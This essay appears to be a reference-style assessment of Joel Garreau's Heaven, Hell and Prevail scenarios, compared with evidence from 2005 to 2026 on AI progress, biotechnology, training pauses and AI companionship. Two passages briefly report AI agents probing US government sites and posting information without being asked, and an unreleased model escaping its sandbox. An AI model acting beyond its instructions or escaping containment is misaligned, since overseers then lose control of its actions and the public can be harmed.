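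"Transcend" also caused a dispute about Garreau's neutrality. He wrote that he tried not to advocate any of the scenarios. But the chapter is about transhumanists, people such as Bostrom who want to use technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. Thompson thought that giving them a chapter showed Garreau's own position, and read the chapter as supplying the means to steer evolution as Prevail proposes. Rubin, in The New Atlantis, also concluded that Garreau was "on the side of enhancement".

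Garreau answered in the journal's next issue, where the editor, Cohen, introduced a new letters section in *A Note to Our Readers*. He described himself as a reporter and said many readers had found his Heaven chapter even scarier than Hell. He had looked for a third scenario because both seemed simplistic. He challenged Rubin to describe a future without enhancement that an open-minded person would find attractive and achievable. Since he hadn't encountered one, he repeated a line from his book that echoes the end of *Huckleberry Finn*: "I elect to light out for the Territory".

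Rubin replied that nobody needs a grand vision. He said people could hope for a world in which their descendants still love, form families and make most of the same mistakes, under better conditions. He also observed that all of Garreau's scenarios, even Prevail, fundamentally alter human life.

Rubin was right about Garreau's sympathies, since a reporter can describe the Territory without choosing to go there. He also noticed that the book has no scenario in which people consider enhancement and mostly decline it, although a scenario about human choice should allow for that.

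### Prevail as a project

Garreau gave up neutrality in 2010, when he joined Arizona State University and set out to help bring Prevail about. The university's profile of him says all his projects there are based on the idea that if DARPA can speed up technology, somebody might also be able to speed up the efforts of people trying to create a future in which humans thrive.

Garreau was already director of the Prevail Project when he spoke at a campus event on April 29, 2010, according to ASU News' *Garreau on military technology forum*. The project's website probably opened in 2011. In ASU News' *Prevail Project launches global gathering place*, he described it as a place where everybody "from my mother to technologists inventing the future" could discuss how to shape that future. The project's goal was to help society's response "match or exceed the pace of technological change". In a video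 described in ASU News' *Garreau gives advice to college students on future*, he told students not to wait for authority figures to act.

The site opened with essays on what prevailing meant. The science fiction writer Bruce Sterling called it a "moral act", because whoever breaks open Pandora's box has to take responsibility for the consequences. Cascio wrote that technologies express human nature and don't degrade it. McKibben, who was one of the worried people in the Hell chapter, was prevailing by leading nonviolent resistance to an oil pipeline.

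If building a technology and blocking one both count as prevailing, the word gives little guidance. In *Taking on Ambitious Projects*, the novelist David Brin (2011) recommended the site that December but called the project "still kind of amorphous".

Future Tense had a clearer purpose. ASU News' *Future Tense* (2020) describes events that put questions to policymakers early, such as which laws would govern a settlement on Mars. The project began when Garreau, who was also a fellow at the Washington think tank New America, noticed that it and the university had similar views on technology. He approached Andrés Martinez, who ran New America's fellowship program, and the two institutions formed a partnership with the magazine Slate. The partners added a science fiction series in 2016, and by 2020 about 120 of the university's faculty and graduate students had contributed to Future Tense. That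 is a good record for a publishing venture, but it doesn't show that governments responded to technology any faster.

Garreau also cofounded Emerge, an annual event at Arizona State University that brought artists and scientists together to "redesign the future", and helped set up Polyplexus, a partnership with DARPA.

### The second curve

In September 2015, Garreau applied Prevail to AI in *For Those Facing the AI Apocalypse*, a column for Stratfor, a company that analyzes world affairs. The broadcaster Bill O'Reilly's website reposted it as *Stratfor on How Machines Could Affect Human Life*.

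Garreau wrote that Silicon Valley had mostly predicted Heaven for almost a decade, but then, within a few months, predictions of doom came into fashion. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and many AI researchers warned that an "intelligence explosion" could destroy the human race, and Bill Gates and Apple's cofounder Steve Wozniak said they shared the concern.

Technologists begin by taking Kurzweil seriously. Then they realize that the same technology could produce the opposite result, and they switch to predicting Hell because they can't see any other possibility. Garreau had seen this happen to Joy in 2000. He thought the warnings were useful and weren't wrong, but he objected to treating a credible scenario as a certainty.

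Garreau's alternative depends on whether people's responses can keep up with technological challenges, which are growing along an accelerating curve. If legislatures and universities respond at their usual pace, the gap between challenges and responses keeps widening. But he wrote that "we have a shot" if people's own uncoordinated responses are also accelerating, on what he called a second curve.

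But the responses have to accelerate enough to keep up with the challenges. If the two start out equal, and the challenges double every two years while the responses double every three, then after 12 years the challenges have grown 64-fold and the responses only 16-fold. The challenges are then four times as large as the responses, even though both are accelerating.

The second curve also goes beyond what Lanier had claimed. He had told Garreau that connection grows gradually and added, "I am not saying it's accelerating." In the column, Garreau looked for an exponential increase in the ways people connect. His examples were Wikipedia, Twitter and eBay, where more than 100 million people dealt with one another without leaders. These show that large groups can organize themselves, but not that they are getting better at handling danger.

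Garreau cites printing as a historical precedent. In 1200, the future seemed to hold marauding hordes and plague. Then, around 1450, printing gave people a new way to store and share ideas, and he credits it with the Renaissance, the Enlightenment, democracy and modern science. No king planned any of this, and much of it happened in defiance of the church.

Printing mattered enormously, but the Renaissance was already under way in Italy by 1450, and the Enlightenment came more than two centuries later. Printers also spread manuals for hunting witches. The example shows that a new medium can transform a society over several lifetimes, so it offers little reassurance if the challenge arrives within a decade.

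Garreau's other main example unfolded much faster. On September 11, 2001, passengers on United Airlines Flight 93 learned by phone what was happening and fought the hijackers, and the plane never reached its target. They worked this out in under an hour, without help from the Air Force or the White House. They all died, but Garreau wrote that they "prevailed."

The example of Flight 93 is moving, and it shows ordinary people responding faster than institutions. But the passengers understood their situation because other planes had already hit the World Trade Center. People can't learn that way from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

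The same difficulty affects his point about nuclear weapons, which nobody had used in war for 70 years. Pessimists call that luck. Garreau answered that when a species makes its own luck for millennia, you have to start wondering how. But any species that can look back on its history has survived so far, whether through skill or luck. He ended the column by speculating that every other intelligent species might have reached the point of controlling its own evolution and "flunked", which would be a terrible record for intelligent species.

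He finished by asking whether readers could become "the DARPA of the second curve", perhaps by studying what makes teams work or how people could understand each other better. He also asked whether people have a moral obligation to use enhancement technology to become more compassionate, moral and wise, and whether that is their only chance of survival. He went a good deal further here than in 2006, when, as a reporter, he only wanted to consider what improvement might look like.

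The comparison with DARPA is also awkward, because a leaderless response has no managers to choose problems or drop teams that fail.

### Connection as a weapon

By 2017, Garreau was worried about the kind of connection he had hoped would save people. That year, he and Brad Allenby, an engineering professor at Arizona State, founded the Weaponized Narrative Initiative to study how attackers use distorted stories to break up a society. Allenby told ASU News (2017) that attackers isolate a group of like-minded people online and feed them messages that reinforce what they already believe, until citizens who once shared principles despite their disagreements no longer do.

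Propagandists have always tried this, but Garreau thought speed and scale had changed it completely. In *The dangers of weaponized narratives* (ASU News, 2017), he compared dropping leaflets from airplanes to hand grenades, and weaponized narrative to weapons of mass destruction. He said information had grown so much in volume, speed and variety that "we can't keep up."

In the terms of his 2015 column, the second curve was falling behind on social media, where he had looked for evidence of it. The defense depended on large companies rather than leaderless crowds. Facebook had taken almost a year to reveal that Russians had used its network against the American election, and Garreau wanted such companies to tell their customers about an attack immediately.

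In May 2019, the initiative gathered about 50 people from universities, industry and the military for two days to plan against threats ten years away. "We think the way out of this is culture and values," Garreau said in ASU News' *Fighting the threats of the future now* (2019). He is now an emeritus professor and seems to have made no public statement about AI between 2023 and 2026.

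## Where the scenarios disagree, and the evidence since 2005

Garreau's spokesmen disagreed about whether software would keep up with hardware and whether people could slow a technology down, and events since 2005 can test both questions. The book also implies that bodies would soon change as fast as machines, and Lanier hoped that people would grow closer to one another. The judgments below on who was right are this reference's, not Garreau's.

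### Does software keep pace?

Lanier doubted that software would work well enough to produce either Heaven or Hell. Large programs accumulate old code and errors, so he expected them to get worse as they grew, even if chips got faster. He told Garreau that a Windows crash would stop any nanobots poised to eat humanity, and insisted he wasn't joking. He also foresaw "the planet of the help desks", where everyone on earth answers calls about broken software for a living. DARPA had a similar worry. Colonel Tim Gibson, a program manager there, said people expect a $10 telephone from Wal-Mart to work but expect a computer to have problems.

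Kurzweil replied that software was improving too, though more slowly than hardware, and estimated that its value doubled every six years. His example was his own company's speech-recognition software, which cost $5,000 and recognized 1,000 words in 1985. By about 2000, it cost $50 and recognized 100,000. The price per word fell 10,000-fold in 15 years, from $5 to a twentieth of a cent, halving about every 14 months. Doubling every six years would have produced less than a sixfold gain over the same period.

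So the example shows much faster progress than Kurzweil's estimate, but the price of vocabulary is a narrow measure. A thousand common words cover most of what people say, so each of the other 99,000 is much less useful. A program can also recognize every word in a sentence without understanding it.

Lanier's critics expected engineers to grow software, using techniques found in nature, instead of writing it line by line. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the Singularity, told Garreau that if people were "still plunking around with software in 2012 or 2015", it would be a very bad sign for anyone expecting the Singularity soon. He said a good sign would be large networks that learned from experience to coordinate difficult tasks, such as air traffic control.

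In 2015, programmers still wrote nearly all software by hand, so Vinge's bad sign did appear. But in 2012, a neural network, a program that adjusts millions of internal numbers as it learns from examples, had easily won a leading image-recognition contest. Today's language models come from the same approach, and they also write ordinary code. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. That doesn't make the software eight times as valuable, and Lanier's complaint was that there was too much code.

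METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, has a better measure. It rates each task by how long a human expert needs to do it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, wrote that this length had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, she guessed it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, one-eighteenth of Kurzweil's six years. The two men measured different things from METR, but the gap is large enough to make it hard to argue that software has stalled.

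The same METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also included tasks that require judgment. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers in mathematics or coding, where a computer can check them, but this is harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

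Kurzweil's Heaven also requires machines to speed up the design of better machines. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that they concluded Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. The main benchmark gave a figure of 1.9, but other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

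A doubling of progress takes much more than a doubling of work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods are speeding up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double progress overall. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor:

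(2 to 3)² = 4 to 9 times as much labor

Cotra raises this to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

Kurzweil's mechanism is therefore at work, but it still depends on people. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Faster labor alone may also not produce a sudden leap, since by Cotra's arithmetic a tenfold increase has only doubled the pace.

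Lanier was wrong that software would stall, but right that it would stay unreliable. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Machine-learning systems also fail in a way he didn't emphasize, by doing things nobody asked for. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, described AI agents that found public information on the Securities and Exchange Commission's website and posted it elsewhere on the Internet without being told to.

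If METR's researchers start using evaluations that AI has designed, Lanier will have been wrong about judgment as well as code. His claim that software is the bottleneck will look much more plausible if progress slows while spending on computing power keeps rising.

### Has the body kept up with the machines?

The second grader in Garreau's law-school scene would be nearly 30 now. She wouldn't have met classmates like the ones he described, in 2020 or since.

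Brain implants have come closest. In 2004, Matthew Nagle, a paralyzed man in Massachusetts, received an implant with 96 electrodes and learned to move a cursor by thinking, much as Belle had moved a robotic arm. Twenty years later, the company Neuralink gave its first patient an implant with 1,024 electrodes. At that rate, the number of electrodes doubled about every six years, compared with every two years for transistors. The number of electrodes is a crude measure, but it shows how much slower progress is when every test requires brain surgery. By January 2026, Neuralink had enrolled 21 people in its trials.

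Garreau's law students also sent each other silent messages. In August 2025, researchers at Stanford reported decoding, with up to 74 percent accuracy, sentences that people with paralysis only imagined saying. This is remarkable for someone who can't speak, but the words went to a computer, not to another person's mind, and people who can use their hands can text more accurately.

Gene editing has moved faster, though almost entirely as medicine. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby, KJ Muldoon, with an edit they had designed in about six months to correct his rare mutation. That November, researchers reported that a single infusion, at the highest dose in a 15-person trial, cut "bad" cholesterol by about half. An edit like this could eventually protect people who aren't yet ill, which would blur the line between treatment and enhancement.

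Athletes looked likely to cross that line first. In his prologue, Garreau reported that athletes and coaches had besieged scientists at the University of Pennsylvania who had bred unusually muscular "mighty mice". H. Lee Sweeney, who chaired the physiology department, said anyone who could clone a gene could easily do the same to people. Twenty years later, the anti-doping authorities had not announced any cases of gene doping.

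The scene's other predictions have fared worse. Nobody can skip sleep for a week and function normally, or stop a wound bleeding by staring at it. As for the vaccine against pain, Pfizer and Eli Lilly stopped developing tanezumab in 2021, an antibody that eased arthritis pain for weeks at a time but damaged some patients' joints.

Life extension is furthest behind. American life expectancy rose from about 77.5 years in 2005 to 79 in 2024, a gain of roughly four weeks per year. Kurzweil's escape velocity requires a gain of at least 52 weeks per year. Drug overdoses and Covid held the figure down, so it understates medical progress, but even a much better trend would fall far short of that rate. In January 2026, the company Life Biosciences received permission to try resetting old cells in people to a younger state, beginning with optic nerve diseases.

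Garreau did better with a question he asked in passing, about what fat people would do when offered a gadget to alter their metabolism. The technology came as an injection, and in a November 2025 poll by the health research group KFF, about one in eight American adults reported taking a drug such as Ozempic or Wegovy.

Garreau's Prevail chapter gave a good explanation for most of the missed predictions. He recalled that *Popular Mechanics* predicted in 1950 that people in 2000 would hose down their living rooms and turn old rayon underwear into candy, and he listed the usual reasons such forecasts fail. One is that the job turns out to be much more complicated than it sounded, which describes sleep, pain and aging well.

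Some of the mental powers Garreau gave the Enhanced now exist outside the body. A law student with a phone can have AI summarize a book in minutes or look up a fact she has forgotten. She hasn't changed physically, and her classmates can use the same tool. This counts against his claim that technology was turning inward, since the most powerful new technology of the past 20 years also works outside the body. The claim would be much more plausible if a trial showed that healthy volunteers with an implant or a gene edit could do something valuable that equally healthy people with good software couldn't.

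### Can people slow a technology?

By Garreau's own rule, resistance counts toward Prevail only if it works and doesn't just push the research abroad.

Heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's genes in a way its descendants inherit, passes this test best. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. In a 2020 survey of national policies, the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo and none explicitly allowed it.

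The restraint may not last. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Preventive, an American startup, had considered working in countries where embryo editing might be legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Preventive says it will go ahead only if research shows that the method is safe. A move abroad would be the kind of relocation Garreau ruled out.

Mirror life is a purer case of scientists stopping themselves. Living things build their proteins from "left-handed" molecules, and a mirror bacterium would use the mirror images of those molecules. Immune systems and natural predators might not recognize it, so it could spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against creating one and asked funders not to support the work. Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, gave up her own project to develop a mirror cell. This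 is relinquishment as Joy imagined it, though it required fairly little sacrifice, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and nobody was making money from it.

AI is a harder test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18, 2026, that OpenAI had paused frontier training after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, cited an incident involving the AI startup Hugging Face and early evidence that a coming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, its November account of its safeguards. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026)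 that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by six weeks, though not because of an accident.

These pauses were real but short, and OpenAI said its September pause had hurt it competitively. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, losing 11 days of progress leaves a company's models able to handle tasks about 6 percent shorter than they otherwise could, and losing six weeks makes those tasks about a fifth shorter.

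The companies have called for more than this. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, said that developers should have to document safety before continuing a major training run. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Hours earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a law to slow frontier AI. But OpenAI didn't explain who would enforce its limits, and until somebody does, its proposal is what Garreau called "mere rhetoric".

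Condon reported in September that President Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States is "leading China by a lot". In November, Bloomberg quoted Trump telling foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Cascio criticized Garreau in 2006 for underplaying international competition as a driver of technology, and the three cases support him. Scientists held back on edited babies and mirror bacteria, which few governments see as a source of national power, while AI companies stopped only briefly. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to share information about AI dangers, which is a start but doesn't slow AI development.

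Two of Garreau's signs concern the machines themselves. He thought Moore's Law might hit physical limits, and chips reached one around 2005, the year his book came out. Their clock speeds, which had risen for decades, stalled because faster chips ran too hot. But engineers kept adding transistors. A leading Nvidia graphics chip had 302 million in 2005, and the company's Blackwell processor, announced in 2024, had 208 billion. That is a doubling about every two years, which is slower than Garreau's 18 months but matches Moore's later figure. Nvidia reached 208 billion partly by joining two large chips together, so the trend is becoming more expensive to sustain.

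All nine of Garreau's early warning signs of Prevail appear below in shortened form:

| Sign | Evidence for | Evidence against | Has it appeared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to the Curve has an effect worldwide | Bans on heritable editing; AI training pauses | The pauses lasted weeks; the US opposes robust regulation | Partly |
| People everywhere want to slow or stop some enhancement technologies | Heritable editing | Startups are pursuing it | Yes |
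| "Inevitable" technologies take much longer than expected | Nanobots, pain vaccines, sleepless soldiers | AI beat many forecasts | Partly |
| Researchers stop work they think too dangerous | Mirror life | AI companies resumed training | Yes |
| Researchers refuse funding for dangerous topics | Mirror-life scientists asked funders to stay away | Few known refusals | Partly |
| Researchers refuse money from corporations or the military | Google dropped a Pentagon drone project in 2018 after staff protests | Google ended its pledge not to build AI weapons in 2025 | No |
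| Moore's Law hits physical limits | Clock speeds stalled | Transistor counts keep doubling | Not yet |
| Software can't keep up with hardware | Large programs still crash | METR's measurements | No |
| Society doesn't change in step with technology | Life expectancy has risen slowly | Nobody agrees how to measure social development | Unclear |

Some items on the list don't depend on human choice. If Moore's Law failed or nanobots never worked, Heaven and Hell would both become less likely. Cascio accepted such failures as part of Prevail, which he thought would come about partly because technologies never work as well as supporters hope or as badly as critics fear. Including them makes the scenario easier to confirm but less about human choice.

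Cascio also noticed that Garreau gave less attention to technologies people might choose to speed up. None of the nine signs covers speeding up a technology, although Garreau's definition of Prevail does. The best example since 2005 is the development of Covid vaccines. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and regulators authorized the first vaccines that December. Governments had paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether they worked. This is far stronger evidence that people can deliberately change the pace of a technology than an 11-day pause is.

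The signs for Heaven are no harder to meet. One of them, according to Scientific American's review, is that the phrase "The Singularity" enters common usage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, but people can use the phrase without a singularity having happened.

Suppose the United States and China agreed to stop the same kind of AI training and allowed inspections. If the agreement held after one country had fallen behind, it would be convincing evidence that people can slow AI. If either country broke it to catch up, Cascio would be right about what drives technology.

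### Are people more connected?

Lanier's connectivity ramp has climbed steeply by the simplest measure, the number of Internet users, which rose from about 1 billion in 2005 to about 6 billion in 2025. But Lanier also cared about the quality of connections, and the evidence on that is less encouraging. In 2023, the US Surgeon General reported that the time young Americans spent with friends in person had fallen from about 150 minutes a day in 2003 to 40 in 2020. The pandemic exaggerated the drop, but the decline had begun years earlier.

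Lanier also wondered what would happen when machines took over everyday human contact, with bots replacing the immigrants who run dry-cleaning shops. Garreau asked whether a bot would ever know a customer well enough to hand over some Thai eggplant seeds with the shirts. AI companions can now remember what their users like, so the question has become whether this attention brings people closer to each other or replaces human company.

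In a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to 404 Media's November 2026 article *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93 percent had at least one strong friendship in person, so AI hasn't replaced human friends for most of them.

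The link with loneliness is only a correlation. Lonely people may turn to AI because they have nobody else to talk to, or they may become lonelier because they talk to it instead of to people, or both. The advice may or may not strengthen links between humans, which are the only links Lanier's ramp counts. A boy who asks a chatbot how to apologize to a friend strengthens one only if he then apologizes.

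Researchers from MIT and OpenAI came closer to an answer in 2025. They assigned 981 adults to different kinds of conversation with a chatbot for four weeks, and those who used it most ended up lonelier. But the participants chose how much to use it, and the study had no group without a chatbot. A better trial would randomly give AI companions to some lonely young people and not others, then count how often each group saw their friends a year later.
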